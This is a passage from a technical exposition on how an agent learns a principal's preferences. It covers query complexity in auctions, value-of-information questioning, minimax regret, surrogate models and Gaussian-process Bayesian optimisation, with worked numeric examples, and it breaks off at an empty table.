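A model that assumes nothing about the utility function doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the relevant theorem for a finite set of options, a finite set of possible scores, and search methods that never repeat a query. For any number of queries and any performance measure that depends only on the scores obtained, any two such methods reach a given level of performance on the same number of functions. If all functions are equally likely, all such methods therefore do equally well on average. This is because every possible score for an unqueried option occurs equally often among the functions that fit the answers so far. The next answer has the same distribution whichever new option the agent queries, so a surrogate fitted to the earlier answers can't predict it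 better than a guess.

For a restricted set of equally likely functions, the no-free-lunch result holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the options always gives another function in the set. Additive functions don't meet this condition, since swapping the scores of two plans usually destroys additivity. Igel and Toussaint show that much weaker assumptions also violate it, such as assuming that changing one feature never moves the score across its whole range. Surrogates that assume smoothness, such as Gaussian processes, depend on assumptions of this kind. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) enumerated all 2²⁴ yes/no functions on the 24 orderings of four items and found that some groups of algorithms were more efficient than others on restricted classes.

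In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020), one of the originators of the theorems, argues that how well a search method performs depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the functions it will meet. He rejects the common reading that no method is better than another in practice, because the theorems use the uniform distribution as a tool, not as a recommended belief. But he is equally firm that it isn't enough to reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed, since they might be non-uniform in a way that favours the wrong method. Weighted by the size of the wins, a method that always climbs towards better scores loses to one that always descends as often as it beats it. Similarly, choosing the surrogate that does best on held-out answers beats choosing the one that does worst only under some assumption about the functions. An agent that relies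 on held-out tests is therefore assuming something about its principal, though hardly anyone would give up the tests for this reason.

The theorem also doesn't rule out finding a good option in few queries. If k of the N options are good enough, random search needs (N + 1)/(k + 1) queries on average to reach one of them. Finding one of the best 1% of the million plans therefore takes about 100 queries on average, with no assumption about structure. However, the best plan may be far better than the rest of the top 1%.

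### Ten pairs of shoes

A function can be short to write down but hard to discover by asking questions. Blum and colleagues illustrate this with a construction by the learning theorist Dana Angluin, in which the n items are n/2 pairs of shoes. A buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a complete pair. She will also pay $1 for one hidden bundle made up of one shoe from each pair, with a separate coin toss choosing left or right for each.

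The hidden bundle is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. The agent already knows the value of any bundle that contains a complete pair. Any other bundle is worth $0 unless it is exactly the hidden one, because removing a shoe from the hidden bundle makes it worthless and adding one completes a pair. The agent can therefore only try the candidates one by one. Exact learning takes an expected 2^(n/2−1) value queries, which is 512 for 20 items and 524,288 for 40, even though a list of eleven bundles completely describes the 20-item function.

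A surrogate that left out the hidden bundle would be right about all but one of the 1,048,576 bundles. An agent that only wants to please this buyer can give her any pair of shoes without asking any questions.

### Learning a function and finding its best option

Blum and colleagues examine this difference for two bidders with utility functions f and g. The agent divides a set S of n items, giving S′ to the first bidder and the rest to the second, to maximize f(S′) + g(S − S′). One bidder can also stand for a marketplace, in which case the agent is helping a single buyer decide what to buy. Extra items never lower a bundle's value, since bidders can throw them away.

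In their simplest example, a collector would pay $100 for the complete set but no more than $50 for any set with an item missing, and the other bidder would pay at most $50 for everything. Any split is therefore worth at most $100 in total, so the agent can do no better than give the collector everything. With 20 items, it can establish this in 22 value queries. It asks for the collector's values for the complete set and the 20 sets with one item missing, and for the other bidder's value for the complete set. It doesn't need the collector's values for the other million or so bundles.

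Knowing one bidder well can make up for knowing little about the other. Suppose the agent knows which m bundles the first bidder wants and what each is worth to her, and that she values any set as much as the best of those bundles it contains. In some optimal division she gets exactly one of those bundles or nothing, because extra items would add no value for her. The agent can therefore find an optimal division by asking the second bidder for his value of the complete set and of what remains after removing each listed bundle, which takes m + 1 value queries. If the first bidder is the shoe buyer, 12 questions to the second are enough, whatever his preferences.

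Learning utility functions exactly can take far more queries than finding an optimal option, even when the functions have short descriptions. Suppose a bidder is satisfied by any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one bundle of exactly that size. To learn this function exactly, the agent has to find the exception, which can take at least 167,960 value queries with 20 items. With two such bidders, the agent can find an optimal division of n items in only 4 + log₂ n queries, or about eight for 20 items. It finds the first bidder's threshold by repeated halving, picks two bundles of that size that satisfy her, and asks the second bidder about the items left over from one of them. If those items don't satisfy him, giving her the other bundle and him the rest is at least as good.

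Random guessing also works sometimes. If neither bidder wants any bundle of more than four items, a random division gives both bidders the items they need in an optimal division with a probability of at least 1/2⁸ = 1/256. The best of about 1,200 random divisions is then optimal with 99% probability, even though the agent has not learned either function.

Finding the best division can also be hard even when approximate learning is easy. Blum and colleagues arrange n items in a square grid with √n rows. One bidder wants any complete row and the other any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the agent can't satisfy both bidders with a row and a column. Each item is also marked heads or tails by a coin toss. The first bidder will also accept the set of all heads, and the second will also accept the set of all tails, so the agent can satisfy both by giving them those sets.

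To locate these sets, the agent has to ask the row bidder about bundles that contain no complete row. Such a bundle lacks at least one item from each row, and she accepts it only if every missing item is tails, which has a probability of at most 1/2^√n. The same holds for the column bidder. The expected number of value queries is therefore at least ½ · 2^√n − 2, which grows as 2^Ω(√n), where Ω means "at least in proportion to". With 400 items this is more than half a million queries, although each bidder's list has only 21 bundles. The growth is still exponential in √n if the agent can also make demand queries with a price for each item. A surrogate can approximate such functions after a polynomial number of queries, but being right about most bundles doesn't help if it is wrong about a bundle in the only division that matters.

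Exact learning is always enough for finding the best division, since an agent that knows both functions can compute it. Approximate learning isn't enough, as the grid shows, and finding the best division can be easy even when learning is hard, as the collector shows. An exception is a class of yes/no functions, each defined by a list of acceptable bundles, if deleting bundles from a list always gives another function in the class. Suppose the agent has an incomplete list for a real bidder. It invents a second bidder who is satisfied with the leftovers exactly when the list rejects the real bidder's share. Any division that satisfies both reveals a bundle that the real bidder accepts but the list lacks, so the agent can complete the list by repeating this search. If finding the best division is easy for every such pair of real and invented bidders, then exact learning from value queries is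 also easy.

Finding the exact optimum can take many queries for very little gain. In another construction by Blum and colleagues, the items are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1) to both bidders, and each bidder values one secret bundle at ½ more than the sum of its items. Finding an optimal division takes 2ⁿ − 1 value queries in the worst case. With 20 items, that is 1,048,575 queries to improve the total value by at most 1, when every division already achieves at least 1,048,575.

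When an agent serves many principals, it may need to model only a few of them. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a lottery over m alternatives that all n people accept by asking individuals whether a proposed lottery is acceptable. In the worst case, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to n. When m is modest, however, one of the paper's algorithms explicitly learns the preferences of only a few people, on average, and checks its proposals with the others.

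### Asking with prices

A demand query can replace a very large number of value queries. The computer scientist Noam Nisan observed that if one of two bidders has an additive function, n + 1 queries are enough to find the best division of n items, whatever the other bidder's function g. The agent asks the additive bidder for the value of each item, then offers the items to the second bidder at those values as prices. She picks the bundle S′ with the largest g(S′) − p(S′), where p(S′) is its total price. The additive bidder values the remaining items at p(S) − p(S′), where S is the full set of items. Since p(S) is fixed, the second bidder's choice also maximises the total value. With 20 items this takes 21 queries, even if g assigns unrelated values to all of the roughly one million bundles. If the additive bidder is a shop with posted prices, only the demand query is needed. The second bidder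 still has to search the bundles herself to answer it.

Demand queries can also replace value queries. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) describes a method by Blumrosen and Nisan. To find how much one item adds to a bundle's value, the agent sets a price on that item, makes the bundle's other items free, and prices everything else too high to buy. The bidder takes the item if it adds more than its price, so the agent can find the amount by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as in the standard gamble. The agent then drops the item, repeats the procedure with the rest, and adds up the amounts to get the bundle's value. If all values are whole dollars below $1,024, this takes ten demand queries per item.

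For general functions, demand queries are exponentially more powerful than value queries, according to *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026). The paper also proves that value queries can simulate demand queries efficiently when there is a compact description of how demand responds to prices. But in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, Nisan and Segal (2004) found a class of functions for which using only demand queries takes exponentially more communication than an unrestricted method.

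Demand queries are stronger still when prices are set on whole bundles instead of items. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, set such prices from the agent's current guess at each bidder's function and offer the bundle that is best under that guess. If the bidder prefers another bundle at those prices, the guess must be wrong about at least one of the two bundles, which gives the agent an error to correct. With these queries, finding the best division is no harder than exact learning with corrections. This doesn't contradict the grid result, which assumes a price for each item.

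A standard method for lists of wanted bundles follows the same idea. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a benchmark. Whenever the bidder is dissatisfied, the agent starts with the bundle she would rather have and removes items one at a time as long as its value stays the same. Each new bundle on the list takes one demand query and at most n value queries, so the shoe buyer's eleven bundles would take at most 11 demand queries and 220 value queries.

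### When preferences can be anything

For arbitrary functions, no type of question avoids the exponential worst case. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that dividing L items optimally between two bidders can take as much communication as listing all 2^L − 1 values of one bidder's function.

The proof pairs each function v with a dual, ṽ(S′) = v(S) − v(S − S′), where S is again the set of all items. If the first bidder has v and the second has ṽ, every division has the same total value. Suppose that two different functions, v and w, led to the same conversation when paired with their own duals. Since each bidder's answers depend only on her own function, pairing v with the dual of w would also produce that conversation, and so would pairing w with the dual of v. The agent would therefore choose the same division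 in both cases. To be optimal, that division must give the first bidder a bundle that maximises v − w in the first case and minimises it in the second. A single bundle can do both only if v − w is constant, and since both functions give the empty bundle zero, v and w would have to be identical. Each possible function, paired with its dual, must therefore lead to a different conversation.

Accepting an approximate solution doesn't help much. With two bidders, asking each to value the full set and giving everything to the one who values it more takes two value queries and guarantees at least half of the best achievable total. But to guarantee any larger share, the bidders have to send at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items, which is 184,756 bits for 20 items. For 40 items it is about 16 gigabytes, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years of continuous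 typing.

Restricting the utility functions can reduce the communication needed. If each additional item is worth less the more a bidder already has, finding the exact optimum still takes exponential communication, but a greedy method guarantees at least half the optimal value by asking each bidder for one number per item. With L identical items, finding the exact optimum requires L numbers, but getting within any fixed percentage of it takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of L.

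These bounds depend on having two principals. A single traveller who knew her favourite plan could name it, but neither bidder in an auction can name the best division, because it depends on both bidders' valuations and each knows only their own.

### Questions are not computing time

All the lower bounds so far count questions or bits of communication and allow the agent unlimited computation between them. They would therefore hold even if P = NP, that is, even if there were a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An agent with an infinitely fast computer would still need an expected 512 value queries to find Angluin's hidden bundle, because only the answers reveal which bundle it is.

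A problem that takes few queries can still be very hard to compute. Doerr's example is finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to each other, which is NP-hard. An agent that can only query a black box can ask about each pair of members, work out the answer offline, and submit it. For 20 members, that takes 190 queries for the pairs and one for the answer, or 191 in total. Similarly, if a bidder's preferences have pairwise interactions, 211 value queries reveal the whole function for 20 items, but Conitzer and colleagues show that computing the best division of the items is NP-hard in general even for these preferences.

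Nisan and Segal think that communication is a more serious obstacle in practice than computation, because software could already find exact solutions for auctions with hundreds of items when the bids were known. Some results about queries do depend on computational assumptions, however. The survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) reports that for many natural classes of functions, a polynomial number of value queries cannot answer a demand query, but this holds only under standard assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly.

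### When the assumed structure is wrong

An agent that assumes a structure can ask fewer questions whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose the traveller's 20 features include six hotels, each worth 10 points to her, and she needs only one. Any two together are then also worth 10, so a pairwise model gives each hotel a weight of 10 and each pair an interaction of −10. For all six hotels it predicts 6 × 10 − 15 × 10 = −90 points, when the true value is 10. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from the 211 answers it used to fit the model, because a model with 211 unknowns can fit them exactly. A tree with a MAX node would have predicted the correct value after about as many questions.

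Extra queries chosen at random can reveal an error that affects many options. The additive model that omits the clash between car and transfer is wrong about every plan with both, which is a quarter of all plans, so ten random checks would have a 94% chance of catching the error. No practical number of random checks would reliably find a single exceptional bundle among a million.

Huang and colleagues replace formal structure with a language model's general knowledge of what people want. Their software agents question bidders in an auction, partly in ordinary language, and estimate the values of bundles they have not asked about. The best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with up to five times fewer queries than the benchmark. Some designs multiply each estimate by 0.75, since an overestimate could make a bidder pay more than a bundle is worth to her. The bidders were also language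 models, whose preferences may be easier for another language model to guess than a person's.

Linear utility is the most common assumption, and a recent medical application tested it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studied what people expect of a system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant, rather than choosing which of two patients should come first. Without structure, the task is intractable in the worst case, because finding the best outcome for just two arbitrary monotone utility functions over d objectives takes 2^Ω(d) bits.

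For a linear function with d weights, any method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons to get within ε of the true weights, because each yes/no answer gives at most one bit of information. In the travel example, the 20 weights have no fixed scale, so there are 19 ratios to estimate. Placing each ratio in one of 100 intervals means distinguishing 100¹⁹ cases, which takes at least 127 answers. The agent can find the best plan with only 20 comparisons, by asking for each feature whether the traveller would rather have it or not.

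The transplant study took about 40 queries per participant. Zilberstein and colleagues compared the linear form with predictors based on language models, which also had access to the participants' written explanations, and found none more accurate. They then optimised an allocation policy for the combined utility function. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both figures are calculated with the learned function, so any error in the linear form would affect them too.

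## When a question, or a whole model, repays its cost

An answer helps the agent only if it might change the agent's choice, and counting queries doesn't show whether any of them is worth asking. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from having an answer before deciding. If the agent expresses the cost of a question in the same units as the principal's utility, it can ask only when the value of information exceeds that cost.

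### Two plans and one question

Suppose one plan is worth 0.5 to the traveller for certain, and a second is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. An agent that doesn't ask can expect 0.5 from either plan. If it first learns the second plan's exact value, it can take that plan whenever the value is above 0.5 and the first plan otherwise. It then gets 0.5 half the time and 0.75 on average the other half, so the expected result rises to 0.625 and the information is worth 0.125.

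A yes/no answer to "is the second plan worth more than 0.5?" is as useful as knowing the plan's exact value. After a yes, the agent takes the second plan and expects 0.75; after a no, it takes the first and gets 0.5. The average is again 0.625, so the agent should ask the question if asking reduces utility by less than 0.125, and it should give up nothing more to learn the exact value. After a yes, asking whether the plan is also worth more than 0.75 is useless, because the agent would take the second plan either way.

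For a question q with possible answers r, the general formula is

VoI(q) = Σ P(r) · max EU(a | r) − max EU(a),

where the sum runs over the answers, each maximum is over the available actions a, and EU is expected utility under the agent's current beliefs. The result is never negative, since the agent can always ignore an answer. In the example, asking whether the second plan is worth more than t has a value of t(1 − t)/2, which is greatest at t = 0.5.

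Being uncertain isn't enough reason to ask. If the first plan is worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, learning the second plan's exact value raises the expected result only from 0.9 to 0.905, although the agent is just as unsure about the second plan. Asking "Is it worth more than 0.5?" still yields a full bit of information but no longer raises the expected result. Asking "Is it worth more than 0.9?" yields less than half a bit but raises the expected result by 0.005. A rule that picks the question with the greatest information gain, the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, would choose the first question. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, criticize such rules for the same reason, that often only a small part of the information matters for the recommendation.

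*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared value-of-information reasoning with methods based on uncertainty in a language-model assistant that answered ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-based methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

The burden of asking is harder to measure. Besides the principal's time and effort, Boutilier counts the computation needed to process an answer, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds the interruption and delay when an agent stops in the middle of a long task. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that a longer interview can also predict people's real behaviour less well, because with each similar question they adapt more to the task and answer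 by methods specific to it.

### An interview that stops when it can

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, designed an interview around the value of information and tried it on prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests carry a risk of miscarriage, but one is riskier than the other in exchange for being more accurate and available earlier. Doctors had been recommending testing to all women over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

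The interview works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions the woman might have. It can estimate this from a database of other women's utilities.
2. It finds the best strategy under its current beliefs. Expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, so the agent can replace each unknown utility with its mean and solve the decision problem in the usual way.
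3. It checks whether to stop. It draws many utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much the current recommendation would lose by comparison. If this expected loss is below a threshold, the agent makes its recommendation.
4. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question. Each question is one step of a standard gamble, and her answer places the utility of one outcome above or below the lottery's probability of the best outcome. This probability is the split point.
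5. It updates the distribution by ruling out the utility functions that contradict her answer, and returns to step 2.

In an ordinary standard gamble, the questions stay on one outcome until the respondent is indifferent. Here the next question is often about a different outcome, because the agent stops asking about a utility once more precision would not affect the choice.

The agent needs to check only a few of the possible split points between 0 and 1. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line in u, the utility of the outcome in question. Suppose the agent would follow strategy A if u is low and strategy B if it is high, and the two lines cross at 0.6. If it split at 0.4, women with a utility between 0.4 and 0.6 would get B, although A is better for them. Moving the split to 0.6 gives them A and changes nothing for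 the others. The same argument rules out a split above 0.6, and if a third strategy is even better after one of the answers, the agent gains more. The best split point is therefore one where two strategies tie, as at t = 0.5 in the example of the two plans. If n strategies are each best for some value of u, at most 2n − 1 points need checking.

Chajewska and colleagues had the utility functions of 51 women who were considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the prior from four fifths of these functions and tested the interview on the rest, repeating this for each possible age of the mother. When the interview stopped at an expected loss of 0.02, it took between 5.9 and 9.0 questions on average, depending on the age. A looser threshold reduced this to between 2.3 and 3.9. The longest interviews took 16 questions. Measuring the utility of all 108 outcomes in the model to within 1/128 would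 take more than 700.

The average loss was at most 0.015 with the stricter threshold and 0.04 with the looser one, but the worst individual losses were 0.087 and 0.28. A threshold on expected loss limits the average over all the women possible under the prior, so it doesn't limit the loss for a woman with unusual preferences. The questions were also relatively easy, because people answer most reliably when they are far from their point of indifference, and the first split point was 0.41 away from it on average. However, the test simulated the answers from the recorded utility functions, so it did not include the mistakes people would make in a real interview. The database was also too small to learn how the utilities of different outcomes are related.

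Language models can take the place of such a database. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. When each question carried a penalty of 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with this method, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent that follows this rule with accurate probabilities can't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities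 less reliable for diseases than for animals.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their assistant on household tasks such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In another test, the simulated user could correct the assistant after it had answered, so a wrong answer did less harm and also gave the assistant information. The assistant then asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. This works only when mistakes are easy to undo, as they are in a draft itinerary but not after buying a non-refundable ticket.

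### Questions that pay off only together

All these methods value a question as if the agent had to decide immediately after the answer. Boutilier gives an example where this fails. Six outcomes form a ring, and the principal loves two neighbouring ones (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05). Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the principal loves. For each pair, one decision leads to either of its outcomes with equal probability. Another decision is safe and leads to a seventh outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

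Without any answers, the safe decision is best, because each of the others has an expected utility of only 0.35. If the agent asks whether the principal loves outcome 6 and she says yes, her pair is either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. Betting on 5 and 6 then has an expected utility of 0.95 if that is her pair and 0.5 if it isn't, which averages 0.725, still less than the safe decision's 0.75. If she says no, the alternatives are even worse. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and an agent that looks one question ahead takes the safe decision.

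But after a yes, one more question about outcome 5 identifies the pair, and the agent can expect 0.95. After a no, it needs two more questions. If every answer is correct, the agent asks 2.67 questions on average. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, it is left with about 0.90, well above the safe decision's 0.75. The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues wouldn't end the interview here, since the expected loss is 0.20, but their value calculation would give no reason to choose one question over another.

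Boutilier's remedy is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting in stages when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the principal's utility function, which stays the same throughout. Questions change only the agent's belief b, its probability distribution over utility functions, and a final decision ends the process. The value of a belief is

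V(b) = max { max EU(d, b), max [ −c(q) + γ Σ P(r | q, b) V(bᵣ) ] },

where the first inner maximum is over decisions d and the second over questions q. The cost of a question is c(q), γ is a discount factor for later results, and bᵣ is the belief after answer r. Since V appears on both sides, the value of an answer includes the value of everything the agent could ask next. One-step reasoning replaces V(bᵣ) with the value of the best immediate decision. The model also allows for wrong answers, which Boutilier sets at 3% in this example.

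The equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and questions. Boutilier approximated V with quadratic functions. For a problem with only four outcomes, this took more than three hours of computing in advance, after which the agent could choose each question within a few hundredths of a second. Because the approximation was rough, the agent sometimes asked nonsensical questions or got stuck in a loop. Exact solutions are still infeasible for conversations in ordinary language, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who look one step ahead, call their estimate myopic. Krause and Guestrin (2009), who study the broader problem of choosing observations, note that one-step selection has no performance guarantee in general. They give efficient methods for planning the whole sequence optimally when the uncertain quantities form a chain.

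An agent with accurate beliefs that looks only one step ahead may stop asking too early or choose a poor question, but it never continues when it should have stopped. If a question is worth its cost even when the agent has to decide right after it, the option of asking more can only make it better. An easy precaution against stopping too early is to check pairs of questions first, which would find the worthwhile sequence in Boutilier's example.

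### When there is no prior to trust

An agent may have no database of similar people, or may not believe that its principal resembles them. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, replace the prior with a set C of all the utility functions that fit the answers so far. The regret of a decision d under a utility function u is what the principal loses compared with the best decision for u:

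R(d, u) = max EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u),

where the maximum is over all decisions d′. The maximum regret of d is the largest value of R(d, u) for any u in C, and the agent chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret. This minimax regret is a guarantee, since the principal can't lose more than that amount if her utility function is in C.

If one plan is worth 0.5 and another is worth between 0 and 1, the agent's maximum regret is 0.5 whichever it chooses. Choosing the first loses 0.5 if the second is worth 1, and choosing the second loses 0.5 if it is worth 0. If the agent first asks whether the second plan is worth more than 0.5, the answer lets it choose with no regret.

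Choosing questions by their worst answer works badly, though it might seem the natural match for this criterion. If there is a third plan that could also be worth anything from 0 to 1, a discouraging answer about the second plan leaves the minimax regret at 0.5, because the third might still be worth 1. Every question has an answer that brings no improvement, so the agent stops before asking anything. In tests on a bidding problem, this rule never asked more than five questions, and at that point the maximum regret it could guarantee averaged 0.8.

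Wang and Boutilier got much better results by weighting each answer's reduction in regret by its probability. They assumed that all utility functions in C were equally likely, but used this assumption only to choose questions, so if it is wrong, the interview may take longer but the guarantee still holds. In the same bidding problem, with 27 decisions and 8 outcomes, the true loss fell below 10% after 5 questions and almost to zero within 20. The guarantee took 20 questions to fall below 10% and 40 to reach 4%. An agent that waits for a good guarantee therefore asks many questions after it has found a good decision.

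Minimax regret also ignores how likely each utility function is. If the first plan is worth 0.45, its maximum regret is 0.55, so the agent prefers the second plan, whose maximum regret is 0.45. It would do so even if almost everyone who had tried the second plan rated it at 0.2. When such evidence is good, ignoring it loses a lot of utility. The guarantee also assumes error-free answers, because a single mistaken reply can remove the true utility function from C. Where the prior is doubtful and the stakes are high, a reasonable compromise is to use the prior to choose the questions and minimax regret to choose the decision. In a test with flights from Toronto to San Francisco, this method reduced the true loss to zero within four questions every time, using a rough prior.

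### When a surrogate pays for itself

Building a surrogate is a larger purchase of the same kind. The agent pays for many answers at the start and recovers the cost over later decisions. Let B be the number of queries needed to build the surrogate, k the number of queries per decision without it, c the cost of a query, and ε the average loss per decision because the surrogate is not quite right. Suppose that asking directly always finds the best option, and that the agent asks nothing more once it has the surrogate. Over N decisions, asking directly costs Nkc, while using the surrogate costs Bc + Nε. The two are equal when

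N = Bc / (kc − ε).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traveller's agent gets a different shortlist of five plans for every trip. It can ask her to score all five each time, which takes k = 5 queries per trip, or it can first build the additive surrogate for 20 features, which takes B = 21 queries. If each query costs 0.01 and the surrogate's errors cost 0.02 per trip, the surrogate breaks even after 0.21 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 7 trips. Both methods have then cost 0.35, and the surrogate saves 0.03 on each further trip.

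| Change to the example | Trips needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| A query costs 0.02 | 6 |
| A query costs 0.005 | 21 |
| Model error costs 0.01 per trip | 6 |
| Model error costs 0.04 per trip | 21 |
| Model error costs 0.05 or more per trip | Never |
| Each round of questions also costs 0.03 in delay | 4 |

The surrogate can be worth building only if kc is greater than ε, meaning that the questions it saves on each decision would have cost more than its errors do. A low query cost therefore favours asking directly. An agent that asks directly has to wait before every trip, while one that builds a surrogate waits only once, so delay favours the surrogate. But if the delay matters only for the first trip, it is a reason not to build a surrogate before leaving.

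The number of reuses is usually uncertain, but each trip saves the same amount, so the decision depends only on the expected number. If each trip has a 10% chance of being the last before the traveller's tastes change, the agent can expect ten trips and should build the surrogate. At 15% it can expect only 6.7, slightly too few to justify building it.

Model error is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It must be measured as the loss on the plans that the surrogate selects, and an agent that takes the highest-scoring plan tends to select plans whose scores are too high. Checks on randomly chosen plans can therefore underestimate ε. A more detailed model reduces the error but costs more to build. Adding all pairwise interactions takes another 190 queries, which cost 1.90. Even if this eliminated the loss of 0.02 per trip, it would take 95 trips to recover that cost.

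The calculation overstates the cost of a surrogate by treating the two methods as separate. An agent that begins by asking directly has 20 scores after four trips. If the scored plans differ enough, one more query is sufficient to fit the 21 numbers. The surrogate then adds only 0.01 to the cost and recovers that on the next trip, though the weights may be less reliable when the plans come from shortlists than when they are chosen for fitting. Other people's answers can also reduce the cost, as in the prenatal interviews, where a database from an earlier study supplied the prior.

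An agent with a surrogate can still ask the traveller which plan she prefers when the choice is close. Suppose the error in the predicted difference between the two best plans is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the surrogate scores the plans equally, asking is worth about 0.02, twice the cost of the query. If it puts one plan ahead by 0.05, asking is worth only 0.004, and the agent should book the trip without asking. The value of asking equals its cost at a predicted lead of about 0.025.

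## Searching with a statistical surrogate

The agent needs to know how far off its predicted scores might be to decide whether a close choice justifies another question. An additive surrogate gives each plan a score but no margin of error. Surrogates that give both are used in Bayesian optimisation, the standard method for maximising a black-box function when only a limited number of evaluations is practical. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in materials research, where one experiment can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) also includes questions to a person among such evaluations, because people will tolerate only a limited number of them.

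The method works as follows:

1. The agent asks about a few options, often chosen at random.
2. It fits a surrogate to the answers so far. For every option, the surrogate gives a predicted utility and a measure of uncertainty.
3. It scores every option with an acquisition function, a rule that favours options with a high prediction, a high uncertainty or both.
4. It asks the principal about the option with the highest score, then returns to step 2.
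5. When it has used up its budget of questions, it chooses either the option with the best answer or the one with the highest prediction.

### Gaussian processes

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal. Two functions define it. The prior mean m(x) is the utility the agent expects of option x before asking anything, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the utilities of x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

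k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the utilities around the prior mean. The lengthscale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between two options' utilities fades as the distance between the options grows.

The kernel encodes the agent's assumptions about the utility function's structure. The additive surrogate is the special case where k(x, x′) is the dot product of the two plans' feature vectors. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that a Gaussian process with this kernel generates random linear functions.

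Suppose the agent has asked about options x₁, …, xₙ. Its belief about the utility of any option x is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

μₙ(x) = m(x) + c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m),

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c(x).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- y is the column of the n answers, and m is the column of prior means for the same options.
- c(x) is the column of covariances between x and each of those options. The ᵀ turns it into a row.
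- K is the n × n table of covariances among the options already asked about.
- τ² is the variance of the random error in an answer. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so τ²I adds the error variance to the diagonal of K. The ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.

The prediction is therefore the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the answers and what the agent expected. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the answers explain.

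### One step by hand

Suppose the traveller's plan is fixed except for her outward flight, which can leave on any hour from 8:00 to 18:00. The agent assumes a prior mean of 50 points for every flight, a standard deviation of s = 20, a lengthscale of three hours and no errors in her answers. She gives the 8:00 flight 45 points and the 14:00 flight 65. The agent must now predict her score for the 17:00 flight.

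Dividing every covariance by s² = 400 gives correlations. The correlation between 8:00 and 14:00 is exp(−36/18) = 0.135. The 17:00 flight has a correlation of 0.011 with the 8:00 flight and 0.607 with the 14:00 flight. The formula gives the two answers weights w₁ and w₂ that solve

w₁ + 0.135w₂ = 0.011 and 0.135w₁ + w₂ = 0.607,

so w₁ = −0.072 and w₂ = 0.616. The prediction and its variance are

μ = 50 − 0.072 × (45 − 50) + 0.616 × (65 − 50) = 59.6,

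σ² = 400 × (1 + 0.072 × 0.011 − 0.616 × 0.607) = 251,

which makes the standard deviation 15.8. The same calculation for some of the other flights gives the following table, whose last three columns are scores from two acquisition functions.

| Flight | Prediction μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
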